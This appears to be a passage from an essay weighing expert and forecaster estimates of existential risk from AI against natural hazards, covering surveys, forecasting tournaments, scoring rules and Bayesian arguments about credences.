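*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the largest survey. In the autumn of 2023, it collected answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. Each participant received a random subset of the questions. The survey used three wordings of a question about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. That outcome is closer to existential catastrophe than to extinction alone.

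| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The last row is the closest match to Ord's 1 in 10, since it covers a century and a similar outcome. The means are about two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high answers.

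Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Yet its median was twice as high. No respondent saw more than one wording, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the two medians can't both be right. The 2022 survey had the same inconsistency, with much smaller samples.

The timing questions produced an even larger discrepancy. Respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. When Grace and colleagues asked about every *occupation* instead, the date moved to 2116. They say that such effects count against the accuracy of the forecasts, and that their participants are experts in AI with no known skill at forecasting. They still regard AI researchers as among the people best placed to make an educated guess.

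Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer, while the median risk estimate stayed at 5% on one wording of the question and 10% on the other. If researchers had derived their risk estimates from a model in which the speed of progress mattered, the estimates would probably have changed too. Researchers may have thought that extra attention to safety offset the extra danger. It seems just as likely that 5% and 10% are round numbers people choose when they mean "unlikely, but worth worrying about".

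Estimates also depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard University answered a close adaptation of the first question in the table. Their mean before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject and answered more than two years after the researchers, so the two figures do not show a change of opinion within any one group. Grace wrote in July 2025 that results from a 2024 round, a direct successor to the 2023 survey, should be out soon, in reply to AlexChalk's question in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025).

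### A tournament that covered natural hazards too

A survey respondent may spend only a minute on the question. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, had to do far more work. About half of the 169 were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of answering short-term questions about politics and economics, and the rest were experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their numbers. The organisers paid for good explanations as well as for accuracy.

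The tournament has an advantage over nearly every other source for comparing AI with natural hazards, because the same people forecast both, over the same period and with the same definitions. "Extinction" meant a population below 5,000, and "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The figures below are the superforecasters' medians for the 78 years to 2100, except in the last row. The pathogen figures come from a separate survey that most participants took afterwards.

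| Threat | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Other natural hazards | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| AI, as forecast by the AI experts | 12% | 3% |

The two rows for natural risks add up to a 0.0061% chance of extinction. At a constant rate, that is about 0.008% per century, or 1 in 13,000, which is close to Ord's 1 in 10,000 and well below the upper limit that humanity's survival suggests. The superforecasters' figure for AI is less than a twentieth of Ord's. Ord's estimates cover a broader outcome and a longer period, but they do so for natural risks as well as AI. So the superforecasters mostly agreed with Ord about natural risks and disagreed with him about AI.

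Even so, they thought AI was about 60 times as likely as all natural causes combined to cause human extinction. For catastrophe the ratio is only about two, because a natural pandemic could kill a tenth of humanity without coming close to killing everyone. They also thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe.

Forecasts varied widely within each group. Normal Tech's essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the quartiles for extinction from AI. For AI experts, the lower quartile was 0.25%, the median 3% and the upper quartile 12%. For superforecasters, the median was 0.38% and the upper quartile 1%. The experts generally gave higher estimates, but more than a quarter of them were below the superforecaster median.

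There were also only about 30 AI experts, and they were not a random sample. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* point out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which concern about existential risk is common.

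The Forecasting Research Institute also found that people who gave high estimates for AI risk tended to give high ones for nuclear and biological threats. Each estimate therefore seems to depend partly on the forecaster's general outlook. If that outlook raises or lowers all of a person's estimates by a similar factor, the ratio between two of them will be more trustworthy than either one alone. This is a modest argument for comparing AI and natural risks using estimates from the same person.

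### Paying for accuracy when nobody can know the answer

Forecasting tournaments normally pay people once the outcome is known, which does not work for questions about 2100, and especially not for questions about extinction. For questions beyond 2030, the organisers used *reciprocal scoring*. Each participant gave a personal forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those who predicted the others' answers most accurately earned the most.

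The idea is that if everyone works hard on the same evidence, their answers should gather around the best available estimate, so a person who wants to predict the others' answers should look for that estimate too. Normal Tech accepts that the method did as well as ordinary scoring on questions about the effects of Covid-19 policies, where the researchers could check it. But the method assumes that more effort brings people closer to the truth and that they have no easier way to guess what others will say. If people's answers depend mainly on temperament, the player who best understands the others' temperaments will win.

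The best scorers gave lower risk estimates. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, and among the top fifth of AI experts it was 0.24%. Hadshar notes that this might be a reason to trust the lower numbers, but the groups had only 16 superforecasters and 5 experts. The superforecasters also scored higher because they were better at predicting one another. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts, and they are a fairly small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together.

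Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of debate, despite incentives to share the best arguments. They think people were probably looking for support for what they already believed, and faced little consequence for being wrong about such distant events. The participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried everybody else was. Some participants blame the format. One recalled waiting over a week for replies in comment threads, by which time it was hard to remember the original reasoning.

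The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a later study of a smaller group, 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. The concerned side put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical side put it at 0.12%. Each participant worked for 25 to 100 hours. They could summarise one another's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain much of the gap. They did not expect most of the gap to close once they learned how AI had developed by 2030.

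### The width of the disagreement

Individual forecasters disagree widely, which a median does not show. Among the 88 superforecasters, the highest estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of exactly zero. According to titotal, the AI experts' estimates for the next few years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Outside the tournament, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose estimate is 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who thinks the probability is effectively zero.

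A few outliers can widen such a range, so it is better to drop the extremes. With the top and bottom 5% of nonzero forecasts removed, the tournament's estimates for extinction from AI still ran from about 1 in a million to 37%. For natural hazards other than disease, they ran from about 1 in 7 million to 1%. The ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest is about six times larger for AI, but the natural range is also very wide given the evidence available from fossils, craters and telescope surveys.

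The upper end of the natural range is almost certainly wrong. If the risk of natural extinction had always been as high as 1% by 2100 implies, humans would have had less than a 1 in 100 billion chance of lasting 200,000 years. A forecaster could defend that estimate only by arguing that modern life has made such hazards vastly more lethal to the species. So about one in twenty of these serious, paid participants gave a natural risk that the evidence all but rules out. Some of them presumably made the same kind of error about AI, but there is no survival record to check those estimates against.

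Asking for percentages may be one cause of such errors. The institute asked 912 college graduates for the same probabilities, and the median answers were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI. In a follow-up, it gave participants from that sample some examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, which lowered the AI estimate by a factor of 600,000.

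titotal attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to stay near whatever numbers are already in mind. People who think in percentages rarely go below 1%, and people who have just read about lightning think in millions. Either version could be the misleading one. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, guessed that the effect would be weaker among tournament participants, since the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a thousandth of the effect would be a factor of 600. Grace and colleagues likewise suspect that researchers are less susceptible, partly because those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers.

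### What has come true so far

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
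| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters did not necessarily underestimate the danger as well, though their low estimate rested partly on an expectation of slow progress. In a survey after the tournament, Hadshar reports, the superforecasters who responded raised their median estimate for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. The AI experts who responded raised theirs from 2% to 6% on the same assumption. Faster progress would therefore make both groups more worried but leave them about as far apart as before.

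Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Both groups expected too much from green hydrogen and from machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not consistently underestimate rapid change. The institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk. The best short-range forecasters' views on extinction therefore cannot be assumed to be more accurate than anyone else's.

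People who are worried about AI can also be good at forecasting its near-term progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a group in which three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes as bad as extinction. The group's median forecasts for tests of AI research ability were mostly right. This again supports their judgement about the pace of AI, but it doesn't test their predictions about the consequences.

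Humanity's survival to 2050 would do little to show which extinction forecast is more accurate. The median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2050 at 1.1%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.03%. Survival therefore has a probability of 98.9% under the experts' forecast and 99.97% under the superforecasters'. Someone who initially gave the two forecasts equal weight should, after seeing humanity survive, give the experts' forecast a weight of 49.7% and the superforecasters' 50.3%. Survival to 2100 would change the weights only to about 49% and 51%.

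The usual way to check forecasts is to compare many of them with what happened, as with weather forecasts. At very low probabilities this takes a huge number of forecasts, and an overestimate of a rare disaster's probability can go unnoticed almost indefinitely. The institute's employee said that low-probability forecasting in general was "very little studied" and that a project to address this was under way. Nobody has yet shown that any group can tell a 1 in 1,000 risk from a 1 in 100,000 risk in a subject like this.

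### Newer evidence, up to late 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, so it can repeat questions as AI changes. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the round of May and June 2026, in which panellists estimated the risk of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. They considered two scenarios for the years to 2030: a slow one, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

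| AI catastrophe by | Experts' median, slow progress | Experts' median, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The tournament's AI experts gave 12% by 2100 without assuming how fast AI would advance, so expert estimates have not clearly risen over four years of startling progress, although the people and the questions differ. The panel's estimates are conditional on scenarios, and by the end of 2030 it should be fairly clear which scenario was closer to the truth. On the experts' own numbers, that would change the estimate by a factor of five. A discovery is unlikely to change the estimated rate of supereruptions that much in so short a time.

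Such results still need careful wording. The average expert on the panel predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that the rapid-progress scenario came closest to reality. An earlier report from the panel presented this as a 23% probability of the scenario, which is a different claim. The Forecasting Research Institute rewrote the finding after critics objected, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

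Panellists also considered smaller disasters, which can happen soon enough to help check the estimates. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. If several such events occurred, researchers could count them, but using them to estimate the risk of extinction would be harder, as titotal shows with terrorism. Researchers have fitted a smooth curve to the death tolls of over 13,000 attacks. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction over fifty years, but this assumes the curve holds for death tolls about ten million times larger than any in the data. A slight bend in the curve would make the estimate a thousand times lower.

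Evidence about particular AI systems has also begun to appear. The AI developer Anthropic has published a report on the risks from its own models, and the independent evaluator METR reviewed it in October 2026. METR judged the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models to be low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. This is better evidence than a survey answer because it concerns real systems that people can test.

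A low risk rating for current models covers only a short period, which accounts for little of the risk in the long-run estimates. The tournament's AI experts put the probability of extinction at 0.02% by 2030 and 3% by 2100, so removing all the near-term risk would lower their 3% to 2.98%. If the low rating rested on proven safeguards, it might also apply to later models, and would then be a reason to lower the estimates for later decades. There is no such reason if it rests on limited capability, because the high estimates concern what happens once models no longer have those limits.

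## The case for one scale: every figure is a degree of belief

People who want AI and asteroids on one scale can accept most of these complaints about AI estimates. They argue that asteroid figures are degrees of belief too, because someone has to adopt a natural hazard rate as a credence before anyone can act on it. On this Bayesian view, a probability measures how strongly a person should believe something given the evidence.

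### From a rate to a credence

Ord puts the long-run average chance of an impact by an asteroid 1 to 10 km wide at about 1 in 6,000 per century, close to the 1 in 8,000 worked out earlier from asteroid counts. A government setting a telescope budget cares about the next hundred years, and it can use the long-run rate only if it judges that those years will be typical. That judgement is no longer sensible for large asteroids, because astronomers have ruled out an impact from nearly all of them. Ord's credence for this century is therefore only 1 in 120,000, although the long-run rate has not changed.

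The extinction or existential figure needs a further judgement about what an impact would do to humanity. On the Bayesian view, the asteroid and AI entries in Ord's table are the same kind of number, but they differ in how much counting went into them. Frequencies still matter a great deal as evidence for a credence, though they cannot replace it. For example, someone who knows that 1% of a certain type of valve fails, and knows nothing else about a particular valve of that type, should have a credence of 1% that it will fail.

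### The betting argument

Putting credences on a common scale is useful only if they obey the rules of probability. The best-known argument that they should goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti in 1937. It uses Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss to one side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains it in detail.

The argument's first premise, as stated in *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013), is that someone with credence *p* in a claim ought to pay *p* × *S* for a bet that returns *S* if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. They should also be willing to sell the bet at that price. The second premise, the Package Principle, is that the fair price for several bets together is the sum of their separate prices.

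The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person whose credence is 0.51 that a claim is true and also 0.51 that it is false. This person will pay 51 cents for each of two bets, one that pays $1 if the claim is true and one that pays $1 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets must win, so the person spends $1.02 and gets back $1.

The inconsistent medians in the survey by Grace and colleagues offer a more realistic example: 10% for a catastrophe through loss of control, but 5% for one from any AI advance. Someone who held both credences would pay $10 for a $100 bet on the first, and would sell a $100 bet on the second for $5. If both bets could be settled, the results would be as follows:

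| What happens | Bet bought for $10 | Bet sold for $5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe through loss of control | +$90 | −$95 | −$5 |
| Catastrophe from AI in some other way | −$10 | −$95 | −$105 |
| No AI catastrophe | −$10 | +$5 | −$5 |

Any set of prices that breaks the rules of probability allows a trap like this. In 1955 John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that no finite set of bets can trap a person whose prices obey the rules. De Finetti called such credences coherent.

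The argument relies on some strong assumptions. A person can refuse to bet, and a bookmaker who reversed every bet would give the incoherent person a sure gain. The Package Principle can also fail for money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. They might take either of two $2 bets but refuse to take both, because losing both would mean walking home. Nobody could collect on a winning bet on human extinction. The argument also assumes a single price at which a person will both buy and sell a bet. Defenders of imprecise probabilities reject this assumption, and many people's choices between urns with known and unknown contents seem to contradict it.

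Ramsey's own version is less exposed to these objections. He objected to incoherent credences because they would make a person's choice depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him". Someone who thinks loss of control is more likely than AI catastrophe of any kind would spend more on preventing loss of control than on preventing all AI catastrophes, loss of control included, even if they never placed a bet.

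Coherence is still a modest requirement. Someone can meet it by giving AI catastrophe a 10% chance and its absence 90%, or by giving them 0.0001% and 99.9999%. The betting argument supports putting every threat on one scale, but it doesn't determine where on that scale AI belongs.

### Numbers for events that happen once

The blogger Scott Alexander defended giving probabilities to such events in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). The essay describes three cases:

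- a fair coin
- a coin that is probably biased, though nobody knows to which side
- an unknown process, perhaps a die or an election, whose outcomes someone has sorted into two groups and arbitrarily labelled "heads" and "tails"

The chance of heads is 50% in all three cases, although we know a great deal about the fair coin and almost nothing about the unknown process. Alexander concludes that a probability is meant to describe the balance between outcomes, not how much anyone knows. Ordinary words work the same way. The right answer is "no" both to whether vaccines cause autism, which dozens of excellent studies have examined, and to whether drinking monkey blood does, which nobody has studied. The word doesn't convey how much evidence there is, but a listener who wants to know can ask.

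This is a good answer to the charge that a number for AI must be a claim to knowledge. But the unknown process gets 50% only because its labels are arbitrary and nothing favours either one, and AI catastrophe has no such symmetry. Alexander says that someone with no knowledge should give 50% to AI destroying the world, and that this sounds absurd because we do know relevant things. Even that 50% depends on how one divides up the possibilities. If extinction, a permanent dystopia and neither are treated as equally likely, existential catastrophe, which covers the first two, gets two thirds.

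Alexander's other main argument is that some people's estimates are accurate enough to be useful. Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters, might say that a president has a 17% chance of impeachment. Events that the team gives a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, and an oil trader who used its estimates would do better than one who guessed. If critics still refuse to call such a number a probability, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" and use it in exactly the same way. He then gives a shmrobability of 20% that AI will destroy all humans before 2100.

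That last step goes beyond the evidence. The 17% is credible because forecasters like these have answered many questions whose outcomes are now known, but nobody has such a track record on extinction.

Investors in financial markets put a price on the risk that a company will go bankrupt, even though that company's past can't supply a bankruptcy rate. Suppose a share will be worth $100 next year if the company survives and nothing if it fails. Ignoring interest and the extra return that investors demand for taking risks, a price of $90 implies a 10% chance of failure. That 10% comes from many people's judgements about one company's situation, and lenders, employees and suppliers all take it seriously. So it would be odd to dismiss the AI figures merely because they come from judgement. Still, the AI figures lack two checks that bankruptcy estimates have, because traders lose money when they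 misjudge bankruptcies and can learn from thousands of other companies.

*Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* questions whether assigning probabilities is a good use of time when we don't yet know what the possibilities are. A poker player who knows the deck and the rules does well to calculate the odds of an opponent's hand, but someone who has never heard of a card game would do better to ask what everyone is doing. An ideal Bayesian already has a complete list of the ways the world could be. People have to build that list, and time spent assigning probabilities to a bad list could be spent improving it. According to the essay, forecasters' long-range numbers would deserve trust if we understood why their short-range ones were accurate and had reason to think the distant events worked in a similar way. For AI, we have little of either. Supporters of explicit numbers can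 answer that governments and donors must act before the list is complete, and that a stated 10% is easier to criticize than an unstated hunch.

### What resilience changes

If a probability leaves out the quality of the evidence behind it, a Bayesian has to record that quality separately. The usual measure is resilience, which is how little the probability should change when new evidence arrives.

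Suppose an engineer doesn't know how often a certain design of valve fails. The engineer can spread belief over all the possible failure rates with a Beta distribution, a curve with two parameters, *a* and *b*, that act like counts of past failures and past successes. The credence that the next valve will fail is the mean of the curve:

*a* / (*a* + *b*)

A new failure adds one to *a*, and a new success adds one to *b*. Here are two engineers who start with the same credence:

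| Credence that the next valve fails | Beta(1, 9) | Beta(100, 900) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 10% |
| After one failure | 18.2% | 10.1% |
| After one success | 9.1% | 9.99% |

One failure nearly doubles the first engineer's credence and barely changes the second's. Beforehand, neither can expect their credence to rise or fall on average. The first engineer's credence has a 10% chance of rising to 18.2% and a 90% chance of falling to 9.1%, which averages out at 10%, its starting value.

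The difference doesn't matter for a single bet on the next valve, because a bet that pays $100 if the valve fails is worth $10 to both engineers. But suppose a failure would cost $100, a safeguard costs $12, and the engineers can test another valve before deciding whether to buy it. At a 10% chance of failure, the expected loss is $10, so the safeguard is not worth buying. If the test valve fails, the first engineer's expected loss rises to $18.20, and buying the safeguard saves about $6.20. There is a 10% chance that the test valve fails, so the test is worth about 62 cents to the first engineer. It is worth nothing to the second engineer, who would not buy the safeguard whatever the result.

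By the same reasoning, weak support for an AI estimate is a reason to fund research that could change what people do, but not a reason to treat the estimate as smaller when an immediate choice depends on it.

In 2020 Gregory Lewis, a writer on forecasting, proposed that people report a precise number along with its resilience, instead of using a rounded figure or a vague word to express uncertainty. A forecaster might put the chance of a famine at 12% and add that another day's work would probably move the estimate by five percentage points. Rounding to 10% would lose information without showing how firm the estimate was. In Ord's table, the AI entry might carry a note that ten years of evidence could easily move it by a factor of five, and the asteroid entry a note that the chance of a large impact is unlikely to move much.

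Resilience is an imperfect measure of evidential quality, though, because it also depends on what evidence is likely to turn up. The participants in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk did not expect most of their disagreement to disappear by 2030. Their credences might stay the same because they are well supported, or because little relevant evidence will appear by then. Forecasters should therefore say what evidence would change their estimates, and by how much.

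### Turning a spread into one number

A person may also be torn between different models of AI risk. Suppose someone gives 90% weight to a model in which the chance of extinction from AI this century is 0.01%, and 10% weight to a model in which it is 10%. The overall chance is the weighted mean:

0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 10% ≈ 1%

The median is 0.01%, because the low model has most of the weight. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities, is about 0.02%. The choice of summary statistic changes the answer a hundredfold.

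Expected-value reasoning multiplies each outcome's value by its probability and adds the results, so it requires the ordinary mean. With 8 billion people alive, the low model implies 800,000 expected deaths and the high model implies 800 million. Weighting these by 90% and 10% gives about 81 million, or roughly 1% of the population. The median would give 800,000 and the geometric mean about 1.6 million, so both would nearly ignore the 10% chance that the danger is severe.

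The mean also has a weakness. In this example, 99% of it comes from the high model, so it depends almost entirely on the weight given to that model. Cutting that weight from 10% to 1% lowers the overall chance from 1% to 0.11%, and a person may have little basis for choosing between the two weights.

The dispute over which summary to use is sharpest for chains of steps like Carlsmith's. For *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022), Bates collected probabilities for a version of that chain from 42 people interested in the subject. The question was whether AI, once advanced enough, would escape control and cause an existential catastrophe. The question had no end date, so the results are not rates per century. Bates then built 5,000 artificial forecasts by drawing the answer for each step from a randomly chosen person.

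| How the answers are combined | Geometric mean of the odds | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|
| Steps drawn from different people | 1.6% | about 9.6% |
| Each person's own steps kept together | about 2.3% | about 17.3% |

About half of the artificial forecasts were below 3%. One low answer can make a whole chain improbable, and high answers elsewhere cannot offset it because no step can exceed 100%. Bates emphasized the 1.6% and argued that we probably live in a low-risk world, but advised readers to look at the whole distribution.

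The figures in the table differ for two reasons. Drawing steps from different people treats their answers as independent, although someone who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the others. Mixing the answers breaks up the consistently high forecasts, which alone lowers the ordinary mean from 17.3% to 9.6%. The rest of the gap comes from the choice of average.

The geometric mean of odds is useful for combining several forecasters' opinions when each forecaster has considered all the evidence. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. On about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the geometric mean of odds scored slightly better than the ordinary mean of probabilities. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the ordinary mean even when combining forecasters' opinions. If one expert says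 1% and another says 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.2%. The ordinary mean is exactly right if one of the two experts must be correct and each is equally likely to be, but the geometric mean may do better if each is partly right.

However someone learns from other people, they end up with credences of their own. If those credences are split between a low-risk world and a high-risk one, a decision based on expected value has to use the ordinary mean. Bates is right that the spread also matters, because a study that could show which world we live in might be worth far more than another estimate of the average.

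### Pulling a noisy estimate towards a prior

An estimate of 10% might be a poor measurement of what the evidence supports. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people should adjust such estimates by what statisticians call shrinkage. They should start from a prior, which is what they would believe without the estimate, and move towards the estimate only as far as its reliability justifies.

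Because these probabilities differ by orders of magnitude, it is convenient to work with their logarithms. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow bell curves on that scale, the corrected value is

(prior / *s*² + estimate / *e*²) / (1 / *s*² + 1 / *e*²)

where *s* is the width of the prior and *e* is the typical size of the error. The larger the error, the less the estimate counts.

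To apply this to Ord's 1 in 10 for AI, suppose the prior is centred on 1 in 10,000, Ord's figure for existential catastrophe from all natural risks together, and is uncertain by a factor of ten. The results depend on how noisy we think the estimate is:

| Typical error in the estimate | Corrected median | Corrected mean |
|---|---|---|
| A factor of about 3 | 1 in 40 | about 1 in 23 |
| A factor of 10 | 1 in 316 | about 1 in 85 |
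| A factor of 100 | 1 in 2,500 | about 1 in 300 |

The last column gives the figures to use in an expected-value decision. Shrinkage partly addresses the complaint about evidential quality, because it gives weakly supported estimates less influence than well-supported ones. The corrected AI figures are still well above the natural total of 1 in 10,000, and even the most weakly supported estimate in the table has a mean more than 30 times that total.

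These results depend heavily on the prior. Alexander thinks it should be low, because most technologies don't destroy the world and the world has lasted for a very long time. But he also thinks AI is more likely to destroy the world than a new way of cracking walnuts is, so simply counting technologies isn't enough to set the prior. Freitas-Groff's reference classes give a range of alternatives. Assuming a constant rate, the average risk of extinction per century is nearly 8% for threatening inventions and about 13% for new, more capable species. With either as the prior, shrinkage would leave an estimate of 1 in 10 almost unchanged. Choosing a prior therefore raises the same reference-class problem as using frequencies.

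If a forecaster has already allowed for the rarity of world-ending events, a reader who then shrinks the estimate to correct for that rarity counts the same evidence twice. The correction therefore suits a raw calculation, such as a product of guessed probabilities, better than it suits a considered credence. Published AI estimates seldom include enough explanation to show which kind they are.

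## The case for keeping AI estimates out of the comparison

This lack of explanation troubles the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the 2024 essay on AI risk probabilities at Normal Tech. They think governments should not base policy on any existing estimate of existential risk from AI, because these estimates are extremely unreliable and lack justification, though they allow that this could change. Their position would rule out using a table like Ord's to divide public money between AI and asteroids. They don't object to such forecasts as research or as an aid to private decisions, and they largely agree with Alexander that a unique event can have a probability.

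### Three ways to justify a number

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic in only three ways. The first is induction from past cases, which is how car insurers work. The second is deduction from a trusted model. In one story, Sherlock Holmes can put the chance of catching a thief at exactly two-thirds because he understands the thief's search for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. The third is personal judgement, where the forecaster hopes that a good track record makes up for the missing explanation.

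Induction works best when past cases closely resemble the new one, as they do with coin tosses. For car accidents, the essay suggests, a different set of past drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can accept. Greece's possible exit from the eurozone was harder to estimate, because it could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction from AI is far less like anything in the past. They think animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution provide no evidence about whether people can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. That claim is probably too strong, but the thousandfold spread in Freitas-Groff's averages supports their view that such comparisons cannot determine a probability.

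Deducing a risk requires a theory, and one exists for asteroids. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, while data from nuclear weapons tests help physicists calculate how much dust would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. For AI, some researchers assume that a human-level system needs about as much computation as a brain, then guess how much that is. Even a good guess would not show whether people could control the system. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold, unsupported claims, along with speculative calculations of catastrophe.

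The contrast with asteroids is slightly overstated, because estimating extinction risk from an impact also requires judgement. The evidence on dust and harvests concerns a global catastrophe, and someone must still judge whether anyone would survive. But the chance of an impact by an object over 1 km this century is 1 in 120,000, so the risk of extinction from such impacts can't be higher than that, even if every one would kill everyone. AI estimates have no measured factor that limits them in this way, so someone who rejects all of Carlsmith's inputs can replace them with almost any values between zero and one.

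Another difficulty, according to a commenter on the essay, is that AI estimates cannot leave out human action. An asteroid estimate can leave out anything people might do to deflect the asteroid, and a government deciding whether to build a defence needs that figure. But people build AI, and a company that makes its product more controllable to please customers may also make it safer. The commenter concludes that probabilities are useless here. Forecasters can avoid much of this problem by stating which policies they assume, as Ord did when he gave 1 in 6 for total existential risk with a serious response and about 1 in 3 without one. Still, an asteroid figure that assumes no deflection is not comparable to an AI figure that assumes a large safety effort.

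### Reasons that citizens can examine

A government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, unlike someone who publishes odds on a horse race, which people are free to ignore. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their main example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, in a form that anyone can download and modify. The companies and users who would lose by a ban could fairly ask for the reasons behind it, and a forecasting panel's estimate of 3% would be a poor answer if the forecasters could not explain how they reached it.

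Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave for their estimates, and found speculation. One idea was that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally wipe out humanity. They found no quantitative models, particularly of what would happen once powerful AI existed. They still praise the tournament for publishing its reasoning. They are most critical of surveys that report only an average, which they think policymakers should ignore.

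This argument is a weaker objection to using Ord's table to set research budgets than to using it to justify a ban or a licensing requirement for AI developers. Spending public money on safety research restricts people much less than either, and governments routinely fund research based on expert judgement.

Releasing an AI system may also need a justification, just as restricting one does. If a company releases a system that might kill people, those people can reasonably ask why they should bear the risk. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, which expects AI to advance very fast, accuses them of applying their standard selectively. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to take seriously the danger that AI will erode social trust or entrench discrimination, but nobody has a precise model of those risks either.

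### Scoring forecasters on rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record cannot make up for a missing explanation, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes people who exaggerate rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who predict different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One forecaster always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so an event with a one in a million chance gets 1%.

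They then ask how many forecasts each person must make before the perfect forecaster has a 95% chance of scoring better. They put the answer at around a hundred million with the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It rises to around a trillion with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). They conclude that this kind of exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable".

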